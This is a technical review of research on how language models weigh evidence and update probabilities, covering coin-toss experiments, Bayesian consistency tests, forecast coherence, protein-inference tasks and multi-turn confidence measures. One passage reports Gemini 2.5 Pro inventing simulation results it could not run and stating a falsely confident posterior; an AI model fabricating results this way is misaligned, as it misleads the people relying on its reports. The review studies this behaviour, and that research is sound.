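*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each prompt described a coin with a fixed but unknown chance of heads. It then gave the model a record of every toss, a count of heads and tails, a source's report of the chance of heads, or an instruction to assume a particular chance. The researchers compared the models' predictions with and without the same new tosses, usually sixteen, of which four or twelve were heads.

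The weight of a belief is the number of new tosses that it counts for. Suppose the prompt contains n old tosses, of which a share π were heads, and m new ones, of which a share κ were heads. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads is

(1 + nπ + mκ)/(2 + n + m)

Let a be the amount by which this probability changes per unit change in π, and S the amount by which it changes per unit change in κ. Then a = n/(2 + n + m) and S = m/(2 + n + m), so

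w = m·a/S = n

With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, so the weight is 64. A different beta prior would change the 1 and the 2 in the formula, but the weight would still be 64. For a language model, the researchers vary both shares across many prompts and estimate a and S from the model's answers.

A model's belief can have the correct weight, w, and still give the wrong probability, because w is a ratio and doesn't change if the model understates every difference by the same proportion. For example, a model that moved only half as far from 0.5 as it should would answer 0.62 instead of 0.74 after 48 heads in 64 tosses, but its belief could still have a weight of 64.

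### What 64 tosses are worth

Li and colleagues asked models for either the probability of heads on the next toss or the expected number of heads in the next hundred. An ideal observer gives the same answer to both, apart from the scale. The table shows what 64 tosses were worth when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary | Next hundred: record | Next hundred: summary |
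|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 22 | 25 | 65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32 | 13 | 40 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21 | 13 | 46 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 13 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 23 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

(Gemma 3 27B too rarely gave a number straight away when asked about the next hundred tosses.)

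Every model gave the record too little weight, treating it as worth between 20 and 53 tosses instead of 64. The weights they gave the summary ranged from 9 to 151 tosses, some too low and some too high. Larger models did no better. The weights differed from 64 by an average factor of 2.1 in the models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest.

Each weight implies a level of uncertainty about the coin. If half the tosses were heads, a belief with weight w corresponds to a standard deviation of √(0.25/(w + 3)) for the coin's bias, which is 0.061 for 64 tosses. When asked about the next toss after a summary, Qwen3 8B updated as if the standard deviation were 0.125, so the evidence had narrowed its uncertainty too little. Qwen3.8 27B updated as if it were 0.048, so the evidence had narrowed its uncertainty too much.

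In a second comparison, which needs no formula for weight, the researchers took records and summaries of 64 tosses that led to nearly the same prediction for the next toss, then added sixteen new tosses. An ideal observer's prediction would be 0.098 higher if twelve of the new tosses were heads than if four were. In Qwen3 32B, the difference was about 0.10 after either a record or a summary, but in Qwen3.8 27B it was 0.11 after a record and 0.04 after a summary. In the other four models with up to 32 billion parameters, the difference was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large after a summary as after a record.

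### How the form of the evidence matters

The smallest models used the proportion of heads in a summary but mostly ignored the total number of tosses. When asked about the next hundred tosses, Llama 3.1 8B gave a weight of about 71 to a summary of 8 tosses and about 52 to a summary of 64. Both figures have wide margins of error, but the weight should have grown eightfold. In Qwen3.8 27B it grew fifteenfold, so that model responded to the total too strongly.

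The form of the evidence also affected whether it showed up in a model's token probabilities or in its stated estimate. When the share of heads in a 64-toss record rose by 10 percentage points, Llama 3.1 8B's token probability for heads on the next toss rose by about 7 points, but its estimate for the next hundred tosses rose by only 0.2. When a reported chance rose by 10 points, the token probability rose by 0.1 points and the estimate by 10. A researcher who measured only the token probability would have concluded that the model ignored the report, and one who measured only the estimate would have concluded that it ignored the tosses.

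The layout of new tosses also mattered. Llama's token probabilities responded to them nearly twice as strongly as an ideal observer's would after a record of 64 tosses if they began on a new line with their own label, but the probabilities did not respond at all if the same tosses continued the line of old ones.

Gupta and colleagues found that models discount older tosses, which may explain some of the low weights. But discounting would make a record's weight fall as new tosses were added. In Qwen3.8 27B's token probabilities, the weight of a 64-toss record rose from 15 to 27 as the number of new tosses increased from 8 to 32.

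### Reports, instructions and the choice of question

How much weight a reported chance deserves depends on its source. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time reports a 0.75 chance of heads, and that if the source is wrong, every chance is equally likely. If twelve of the next sixteen tosses are heads, the probability that the source is right rises to about 99%. If only four are heads, it falls to about 1%, and an ideal observer almost completely disregards the report. An ideal observer would also trust a less reliable source less from the start. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3 32B both discounted an unreliable source at first and moved further from that source's report after new tosses.

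Changing the question had a large effect on these weights. Qwen3 8B treated a reported chance as worth 288 tosses when asked about the next hundred tosses, but only 10 when asked about the next toss. Llama 3.1 8B did not move from the reported chance at all when asked about the next hundred, but gave it a weight of 54 tosses when asked about the next one. A model instructed to assume a particular chance should keep to it regardless of new tosses. All six did when asked about the next hundred tosses, but four moved away from it when asked about the next toss.

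Some of these weights are averages of very different answers. After a summary and sixteen new tosses, Qwen3 235B repeated the old proportion in 74% of its answers about the next hundred tosses. Its other answers used the new tosses in various ways. If half of a model's answers repeated the old proportion and the other half were ideal, its weight for 64 tosses would be 146, although no single answer gave them that weight. Some of the variation between questions may therefore reflect how often a model ignores new evidence rather than how firmly it holds a belief.

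### Whether models keep a count

Li and colleagues propose that these models reread the prompt and make a new estimate each time they answer, rather than keeping a count of the evidence. The weight of a model's belief would then depend on what it recovers from the prompt on that reading. This would explain why a small model can use the proportion given in a summary but miss the total, and why the weight changes with the question.

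They tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B by hiding the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything after the record. The network had processed the last 16 tosses with access to the earlier ones, so those 16 could still have carried a running count. But the record's weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2, and its influence on the prediction fell by about as much. In Qwen3.8 27B, they copied the network's internal state at the end of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record. The short record's weight stayed at about 2, compared with 21 for the long one.

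Another test used steering, which changes a model's internal activations directly, to make the model predict as if a record of sixteen tosses had contained more or fewer heads. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, at most 24% of this effect remained after sixteen new tosses, compared with about 42% of the effect of real tosses. An irrelevant passage of the same length did not remove the steered effect. This fits the rereading account, because the prompt contained no tosses to support the steered prediction. In Qwen3.8 27B, however, 34–61% of the steered effect remained, compared with 29% for real tosses. This might be because most of that model's layers carry a compressed state forward instead of accessing earlier text directly, but the researchers could not test another model of this kind.

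The researchers also wrote down seven predictions before testing the three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. Eight of the fourteen results they could evaluate matched the predictions. The predictions that weight would depend on the question and the form of the evidence held in five of six cases, but those about the exact pattern held in only three of eight.

Reasoning before answering largely corrected the weights. The three models tested this way gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw a record of the tosses or a summary of the counts. Without reasoning, the same models gave the record a weight of 17 to 30 and the summary a weight of 16 to 107. After new tosses, each model added the old and new counts and calculated a proportion from the total in at least 94% of its written reasoning. The models sometimes miscounted a record, and Qwen3.8 27B then answered from the wrong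 count in 179 of 183 cases. Most miscounts left the total close to 64, so the weight was still about right. Reasoning about a record took a median of roughly 1,900 to 11,100 tokens, more than twice as many as reasoning about its summary.

These results show that the models can weigh evidence correctly once the counts are in the text, but not that a model has to write the counts out. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64 in both record and summary form, although it still reasoned on 5% of prompts. GPT-6 Sol gave a record a weight of 67 to 72 and a summary 39 to 49. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight of 66, but its reasoning cannot be switched off, and it reasoned on 98% of prompts. The researchers could not see how these commercial models arrived at their replies. They also had to use a different prompt, which in Qwen3 32B lowered the next-toss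 weights from 53 to 30 and from 42 to 23.

Gemini could have produced these results either by storing a count of the tosses or by rereading them accurately. A model that recounted the tosses perfectly every time would behave exactly like an ideal observer, so not having a stored count is a problem only if the model rereads poorly or the original text is no longer available.

### What a single answer leaves out

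To tell whether a model's uncertainty has narrowed, a researcher has to add more evidence and measure how far the model's answer moves. A single prediction or confidence score cannot show this. After 32 heads in 64 tosses, a model that answers 0.5 may have ignored the tosses or given them a weight of 13 or 107, and checking its calibration on the next toss would not distinguish these cases.

A model's stated probability interval could in principle show how much evidence its belief is worth without giving the model new evidence, because more evidence should make the interval narrower. But the interval's width would have to match how far new evidence moves the model's answers. Yang and colleagues compared interval widths with error rates, not with how far later evidence moved the answers.

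When an AI system shortens a long conversation to save space, replacing a record with its summary may leave the model's current prediction unchanged but alter its response to later evidence. For predictions about the next toss, switching to a summary reduced the weight from 32 to 13 in Qwen3 8B but raised it from 28 to 107 in Qwen3.8 27B, so no single correction would work for both. Including the total in the summary helps only if the model uses it.

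The weight of evidence is unusually easy to define for coin tosses, because every toss counts equally and the total is known. Documents and expert opinions are more like the reported chance, which the models treated differently even when they reasoned. After new tosses, Qwen3.8 27B most often ignored the report, while Qwen3 32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. On average, the three reasoning models gave the report as much weight as 3 to 9 tosses, but there is no correct figure to compare this with unless we specify a statistical model of the source.

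## Stated beliefs over a series of observations

The correct update is harder to calculate for most evidence than for coin tosses. When a model states a probability after seeing a document or an experimental result, researchers judge it by one of two standards. Under the external standard, they compare the model's posterior with a correct one, calculated from a prior and likelihoods they fixed themselves. Under the internal standard, they compare it with the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods.

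A model can meet one standard and fail the other. In the earlier fault test, which is right 90% of the time, the correct probability after a positive result is 0.5. If a model puts the test's accuracy at 99%, an answer of 0.92 would be consistent with that estimate but wrong. An answer of 0.5 would be correct, but it would contradict the model's own estimate of the test's accuracy.

The internal standard doesn't require a correct answer, so it can apply to almost any question, but extreme likelihoods make it easy to meet. In one part of *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite because the model assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Any prior above zero then leads to a posterior of 1, so a consistent answer shows little about how the model weighs evidence.

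### Whether larger models are more consistent

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, applied the internal standard to token probabilities. One of their texts continues "My favourite author is" with either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. They measured how far the odds between the two names shifted when the text first expressed a liking for "social observers". They also measured how much more probable that remark was after one name than after the other. For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires

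log [P(c₁ | x)/P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁)/P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁)/P(x | c₂)]

The left side is the update the model makes, and the right side is the update its own likelihoods imply. The researchers compared the two sides in 6,460 cases per model, using texts GPT-4o had written in ten categories. Their main measure is the correlation between the two sides. The last column of the table is calculated from the slope, the average change in the actual update per unit of the implied update.

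| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Change in odds when the implied change is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.2 times |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 3.0 |

Larger models were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size across all the models tested. But the consistency measure can't detect updates of the wrong size, since a model that always updated half as much as it should would still get a perfect correlation. The slope can detect them, and it was below 1 for every model, so the evidence narrowed their uncertainty less than their own likelihoods implied.

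Some of that shortfall may come from the measurement. The probability of a whole sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and random error in the implied update lowers the slope even for a perfectly consistent model. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall is linked to the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names. They tested only models with no instruction training and at most 15 billion parameters.

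Consistency can also decline over a series of observations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses a similar correlation to track models over repeated rounds of interaction. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than their stated beliefs did, but updating got worse as the interaction went on.

### When inconsistent updates work better

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. They measured the "information processing gap", or deviation from a Bayesian update. According to Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the comparison used four fixed hypotheses and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the product of the model's own priors and likelihoods. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others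 seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often did better on the tasks than exact Bayesian updating.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities do not describe the world accurately, and the fault test shows how that could happen. The model that estimates the test's accuracy at 99% gets 0.92 if it follows Bayes' rule. If it updates its log odds only half as far, it gets 0.53, close to the correct 0.5. The low slopes that Imran and colleagues found could therefore sometimes be useful, because a model whose likelihoods are too extreme should update less than they imply. Forcing such a model to be consistent would make its answers worse unless someone also corrected its likelihoods.

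Inconsistency doesn't always help, though. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) reports that models' priors were often more accurate than their posteriors, even though the posteriors used more information. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for finding surprising scientific hypotheses, gives an example of a model dropping its prior altogether. The model believed strongly in a hypothesis but put it at 0.51 after seeing the experimental evidence. Bayes' rule gave 0.74 from the same prior and evidence, so the system combines the two outside the model.

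### Coherence within and across conversations

A posterior is hard to interpret if the model's probabilities contradict each other. Filbry and colleagues looked for contradictions in forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. They used ten scenarios to test each of three rules: an event and its opposite must have probabilities that sum to 1, an event can't be less probable than a special case of it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

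Gemini broke all three rules when asked each question in a separate conversation. It gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and anyone else a 55% chance. It thought Russia more likely to control at least 75% of Donbass than at least 70%. It also gave a 3% chance to at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance to a death toll in "four figures". Breaking these rules leads to a sure loss in betting. For example, someone who paid 50 cents and 55 cents for one-dollar bets on the two election outcomes would lose 5 cents whoever won.

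Across separate conversations, violation rates were above 50% for almost every model and rule. Within a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, Gemini broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one.

These rates probably exaggerate the problem across conversations, because Filbry and colleagues counted every violation, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness. A model whose answers varied by a percentage point around coherent values would fail most of the tests. One pair of descriptions also differs in meaning, since a court can temporarily block mail-in ballot restrictions without striking them down. The discrepancies still matter for the internal standard, because asking for a prior, a likelihood and a posterior in separate conversations adds them to any error in updating.

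### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested how models update over a series of observations in two settings. In Twenty Questions, which uses the internal standard, the model tries to identify one of 40 animals. It keeps a changing list of candidates, asks a yes-or-no question and rates how well each candidate fits all the answers so far. The researchers turned these ratings into probabilities. For comparison, they asked the model how likely each answer would be for each animal separately, then multiplied the results.

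Suppose the model gives each of five answers a 0.9 chance if the animal is a wolf and a 0.6 chance if it is a fox. If the two animals start at even odds, the wolf's probability should rise to 0.88, because 0.9⁵ is 7.6 times as large as 0.6⁵. But if the model rates the overall fit of the five answers at 0.8 for the wolf and 0.5 for the fox, the wolf's probability is only 0.62, because the model hasn't accumulated the evidence even though it judged each answer consistently.

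The second setting, ProteinWorld, uses the external standard. Each of its five invented worlds has eight types of protein, six experiments and made-up names, so models can't rely on memory. The prompt states the prior and all the probability distributions needed to calculate the posterior. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute of the unknown protein exactly. In the hard version, attributes depend on each other in complicated ways and the likelihoods have no exact formula, so the researchers estimate the correct posterior by simulation.

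Without reasoning, none of the five open models updated accurately in either setting, and their probabilities were already far from the Bayesian ones after a few experiments. By the end, an ideal agent that chose its own experiments assigned the right answer a probability more than 0.30 higher than any of the models did. The weaker models almost never identified the animal.

Reasoning greatly reduced the errors in the three models that supported it. Their posteriors in the simple protein worlds were nearly exact after any number of experiments. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in the protein worlds were arithmetic slips and answers that ran out of space. The models also spent thousands of tokens rechecking posteriors that were already correct. (Writing out the counts had a similar effect on the weight of coin tosses.)

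The gain in Twenty Questions is harder to interpret because the researchers measured beliefs from token probabilities when reasoning was off and from written probabilities when it was on. Some of the difference may come from this change in method.

Choosing good experiments is a separate skill from updating on their results. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that reasoning greatly improves inference but only modestly improves the choice of what to observe. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning matched the ideal agent throughout the simple protein task, but the later turns are a weak test of choosing experiments because the task has six experiments and six turns.

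### Narrowing too fast and too slowly

Filbry and colleagues found that without reasoning, the stronger models often picked the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability. In one case, four proteins started at 0.25 each (2 bits of entropy). A single measurement should have moved one of them to 0.967 and another to 0.033, leaving 0.21 bits. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave them 0.643 and 0.357, leaving 0.94 bits. The measurement was about 29 times as likely for the first protein as for the second, but the model updated as if it were 1.8 times as likely, so its uncertainty narrowed too little. With reasoning, it got the exact answer.

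In a hard world, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite error. The table shows its probabilities after two experiments and the entropies calculated from them.

| | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiments | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 2.00 |
| Correct posterior | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 | 1.94 |
| Reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 | 0.79 |
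| Reasoning, with simulation forbidden | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.99 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 | 1.92 |

The two experiments provided almost no evidence about which protein was correct, but Gemini assigned 85% probability to one of them. It had set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but it couldn't run one, so it made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced whole distributions with their averages and wrongly assigned two proteins zero probability, which no later evidence could raise. Once it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein, and its posterior was nearly exact. Gemma 4 31B identified that it couldn't run code and used approximations instead, so not all reasoning models make up results.

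Whether a model has narrowed too fast depends on the correct posterior, not on which protein turns out to be the right one. If the right protein was Somatoplexin, Gemini's 0.847 would look better than the correct 0.261. Averaging over many cases doesn't fully solve this if the score is the probability given to the right protein. If each protein is right as often as the correct posterior implies, the correct posterior and Gemini's probabilities both score 0.27 on average. Putting all the probability on Chronocortin would score higher, at 0.36.

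Filbry and colleagues use this score to measure performance and expect the ideal agent to get the best score in the long run, but the score can reward false certainty. Their other measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, doesn't have this flaw, and Gemini's invented answer has a divergence of 1.5 bits. When models matched the ideal agent's performance in the protein worlds, their divergence was also close to zero, so the main conclusion still holds.

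The protein tasks test whether a model can calculate a posterior from likelihoods given in its prompt. A doctor or scientist usually has to supply the likelihoods, and a model that calculates perfectly from inaccurate likelihoods will still get the wrong posterior, as Chen and colleagues found.

### Beliefs that move predictably during reasoning

Reasoning can also change a model's belief when no new evidence has arrived. Under the martingale property, the starting belief shouldn't predict the direction of the change. *Martingale Score* tests this by fitting a straight line to many changes in belief:

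change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

A positive M means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. A negative M suggests overreaction. If M is 0.1, beliefs that start at 0.8 move up by 0.06 more than beliefs that start at 0.2. A drift that affects every belief equally doesn't affect M, because it changes only the constant.

The study tests six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debatable opinions from an online forum and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated how strongly each step supported a claim. M was positive in 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall average. But when two copies of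 a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of 18 values of M were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

On forecasting questions, setups with larger scores also had worse Brier scores. This suggests that the models often became more confident in their first guess without good reason, although other differences between the setups could contribute. Random error in the scored beliefs can't explain the positive values, because overestimating the starting belief makes the change look smaller, which pushes M down. But hedged opening sentences could push M up. If a model leans strongly toward "yes" from the start but states this clearly only in its conclusion, its belief will appear to become entrenched.

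When new data arrive, models can make the opposite error. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* reports that reasoning models choosing laboratory experiments overreacted to results. They seemed to discard most of their prior in the first update, and later updates were better calibrated. Random error would also look like overreaction, since it lowers M and adds movement. But the pattern fits the *AutoDiscovery* example, where the model dropped its prior after seeing the evidence. Models may therefore keep a first guess while reasoning alone but abandon it too easily when new data appear.

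### Training on an ideal reasoner's answers

Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to train language models to update better on evidence. In the task, described in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a model recommends flights to a simulated user over five rounds. Each round, the model picks one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, then learns which one the user wanted. Most models stopped improving after the first round. People improved more, but neither people nor models matched a Bayesian program, which was right 81% of the time in the last round.

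Even the program can't learn everything about a user in that time. If all 624 users, each with different preferences, are equally likely, identifying one takes 9.3 bits of information. A choice among three flights provides at most 1.6 bits, so the four choices before the last recommendation provide at most 6.3 bits.

The researchers trained models either on the flights the users wanted (oracle teaching) or on the program's recommendations, including its wrong early guesses (Bayesian teaching). Both helped, but Bayesian teaching helped more, and the resulting models agreed with the program about 80% of the time. They also did better at recommending hotels and online shopping products, although they had been trained only on flights.

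Training on the program's recommendations works better than training on the users' real choices, even though some of the recommendations are wrong. This is probably because a model can learn the pattern from fewer examples when each recommendation depends only on the earlier observations. A user's choice also depends partly on preferences that those observations don't yet reveal, which makes it a noisy training signal. With unlimited data, training on the users' choices should lead to the same predictions, as it does for networks trained on artificial data.

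The disadvantage is that a recommendation shows which flight the program rated highest but not how certain that rating was. Training on it rewards a model for giving that flight all the probability, even when the program rated another almost as highly. A model can therefore make good recommendations without having narrowed its uncertainty by the right amount.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined what this training changes inside a model. After Bayesian training, Gemma 2 9B chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% after oracle training and about a third, the chance level, after neither. Changing the order of the user's earlier choices made no significant difference. The spread of the model's probabilities over the three flights also followed the program's uncertainty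 more closely after Bayesian training (a correlation of 0.61) than after oracle training (0.30).

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read beliefs about the user's preferences from the network's activations. These beliefs were closer to the program's after Bayesian training. Inserting a different belief into the network partly changed its recommendations, but no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect. Copying beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model into the oracle-trained one improved its choices, but they were still worse than the Bayesian-trained model's, so the oracle-trained model both had less accurate beliefs and used them less well.

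Bayesian teaching requires training tasks for which someone can already calculate the ideal answers. The gains on hotel and shopping tasks are encouraging because those tasks didn't require an ideal program. But the gains are in accuracy, and all the tasks involve inferring preferences from choices. Nobody has shown that the training would help a model judge a medical report or a historical document.

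### Calculation and belief

If a person calculated a posterior on paper and then relied on it, we would normally say she believed it. The same test could apply to a model that works through Bayes' rule in its reasoning or runs a simulation, though one might object that the model is only calculating a number and doesn't believe it. Betz and Richardson (2023) argued in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* that suitably trained language models hold degrees of belief. Other work avoids the question. *BASIL* (2025), for example, defines a model's belief as the probability it gives when asked and assumes nothing about its internal states.

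A correct posterior is equally useful to a scientist who needs only the number, whether or not the model believes it. Belief matters when the model has to act on the number, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* reports that models' bets on a prediction market often went against the probabilities they had just stated. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) finds that models' actions reveal information that their stated beliefs leave out, though less so in the strongest models.

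It also matters whether the belief persists. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which the model secretly picks a target and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The target tended to change during the game. Contradictions between forecasts in separate conversations are a similar problem. As with the coin tosses, recalculating the belief each time is enough only while the model can still see all the evidence.

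Filbry and colleagues recommend letting models reason and run code, and keeping an explicit record of their beliefs that carries over between conversations. If the observations are independent given each hypothesis, the record needs only the complete posterior, which becomes the prior for the next observation. Recording only a single prediction would lose the weight of the evidence.

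## Confidence as clues accumulate

For most questions, nobody can calculate the correct posterior. But a researcher who knows the answer can reveal clues one at a time and check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy after each one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, with two guessing games and two sets of quiz questions. They wanted confidence to match accuracy at every stage and to rise as useful clues came in. The first requirement is sound, but even a perfect reasoner's confidence would sometimes fail to rise after a useful clue.

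The experiments used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, all released in 2024, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current models.

### Guessing games and quiz questions

In Twenty Questions, the clues are yes-or-no answers about a hidden object, such as a television. In the city game, they are answers to open questions, such as what the climate is like. To create the dialogues, one language model was given the answer and provided hints, while another guessed after each hint and judged whether any other answer still fitted. A dialogue ended when the guess was right and the guesser judged that no other answer fitted. The researchers discarded dialogues that never met both conditions, which left 226 objects and 223 cities, with dialogues averaging seven or eight turns. The tested models read these fixed dialogues, so they didn't have to choose questions.

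The quiz questions in *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) have only one correct answer from the start, but their early clues are obscure. One question, whose answer is the surname Coltrane, begins with a musician who arranged excerpts from Stravinsky's *The Firebird* and ends with the saxophonist who made *Giant Steps*. The question writers saw GPT-3.5's guess after every sentence and revised their clues so that it would keep guessing wrong until near the end. They also welcomed clues that made it confidently wrong, so some early overconfidence is built into these questions. Sung and colleagues compared models such as GPT-4 with experienced quiz players and found that, as the clues accumulated, players who had the right answer became more likely to buzz in, while models that had it became less likely to.

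After every clue, Zhang and colleagues had the model guess and then measured its confidence in that guess in five ways. For the first two, the model stated its confidence, either immediately or after reasoning. For the third, it answered the question repeatedly, and the researchers counted how many answers agreed with the guess. The other two were P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, and a new measure called P(Sufficient).

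Because the dialogues differ in length, the researchers grouped the guesses by how far through the dialogue they came. They compared average confidence with accuracy in each of the B groups and averaged the gaps:

calibration error = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy − average confidence|

This compares only averages, so a low error doesn't show that the confidence separates right guesses from wrong ones.

The study used a statistic called Kendall's tau to test whether confidence rises over a dialogue. Tau is the number of pairs of turns in which the later confidence is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, confidences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 give (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Confidence that rises at every turn gives 1, and confidence with no trend gives about 0. The size of the rises doesn't matter, so going from 0.90 to 0.93 in three small rises also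 gives 1.

### Asking whether the clues are enough

To measure P(Sufficient), the researchers ask the model whether the information so far is enough to conclude that the answer is exactly its guess, and take the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next token. A guess can be right even when the clues don't settle the answer. If four cities fit the clues equally well, a guess has a one in four chance of being right, so an ideal reasoner would give a P(True) of 0.25 but a P(Sufficient) of 0. Because P(Sufficient) doesn't estimate the chance of being right, accuracy is an odd standard for it.

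Even so, it did better than the other measures for both larger models in the city game. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B, error | Llama 3.1 70B, tau | Qwen2.5 72B, error | Qwen2.5 72B, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 65.5 | 0.17 | 67.0 | 0.53 |
| Stated after reasoning | 70.2 | 0.18 | 64.6 | 0.79 |
| Agreement of repeated answers | 56.9 | 0.03 | 68.9 | 0.13 |
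| P(True) | 80.0 | 0.03 | 57.6 | 0.55 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.3 | 0.82 | 28.3 | 0.84 |

P(Sufficient)'s calibration error ranged from 5.3 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 45.9 for Qwen2.5 72B on Twenty Questions. Its tau ranged from 0.39 for Llama 3.1 8B on Twenty Questions to 0.84 for Qwen2.5 72B in the city game. P(Sufficient) had the lowest calibration error in nine of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and the highest tau in eight. Agreement was sometimes better calibrated, as with Llama 3.1 8B on GRACE, where its error was 10.6 points and P(Sufficient)'s was 23.8.

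In the city game, the models named the right city only 13–19% of the time, averaged over all turns, so a measure that always reported zero confidence would have an error of roughly 13–19 points. Of the 20 combinations of model and measure, only P(Sufficient) with Llama 3.1 70B had a lower error.

### Empty hints and summaries

Confidence could rise just because a conversation gets longer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real hint in the guessing games with an uninformative one, such as the fact that the city has people living in it. The table shows some average confidences from the city game, in percent.

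| Model and measure | Before the hint | After an empty hint | After a real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) | 73.6 | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, agreement | 52.4 | 53.2 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, P(Sufficient) | 14.3 | 3.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, stated confidence | 68.9 | 67.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, P(True) | 52.0 | 66.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, P(Sufficient) | 65.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 |

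Prompt length affected P(True). In Qwen2.5 72B, an empty hint raised it by 14.6 points, half as much as a real hint did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the empty hint raised it more than the real one did.

In Llama 3.1 70B, P(Sufficient) fell from 14.3% to 3.0% after an empty hint and rose to 27.6% after a real one. Zhang and colleagues see the fall as a strength of the measure, because it shows that added length alone doesn't raise the score. But an empty hint should leave confidence unchanged. For a single belief to fall that far, the new evidence would have to be more than five times as likely when the clues are insufficient as when they are sufficient, and the fact that a city has inhabitants is not such evidence. A model might infer from such a pointless question that the questioner was still far from an answer, but the prompt included an instruction to use only the information and hints provided.

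For Qwen2.5 72B, P(Sufficient) fell by 11.8 points after an empty hint and by 13.0 after a real one, so the two kinds of hint had nearly the same effect. Agreement among Llama 3.1 70B's answers came closest to the right pattern, with almost no change after an empty hint and a rise of 19.9 points after a real one. This held only in the city game. In Twenty Questions, the same measure fell slightly after either kind of hint.

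Confidence also depended on the form of the clues. When the researchers put a short summary of the same clues in a single prompt, accuracy typically changed by only a point or two, so confidence should have barely moved. In Twenty Questions, however, P(Sufficient) fell from 63.1% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 34.8% to 15.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. This brought Qwen's confidence closer to its accuracy of about 25%, but Llama's confidence had already matched its accuracy of about one third and was now too low.

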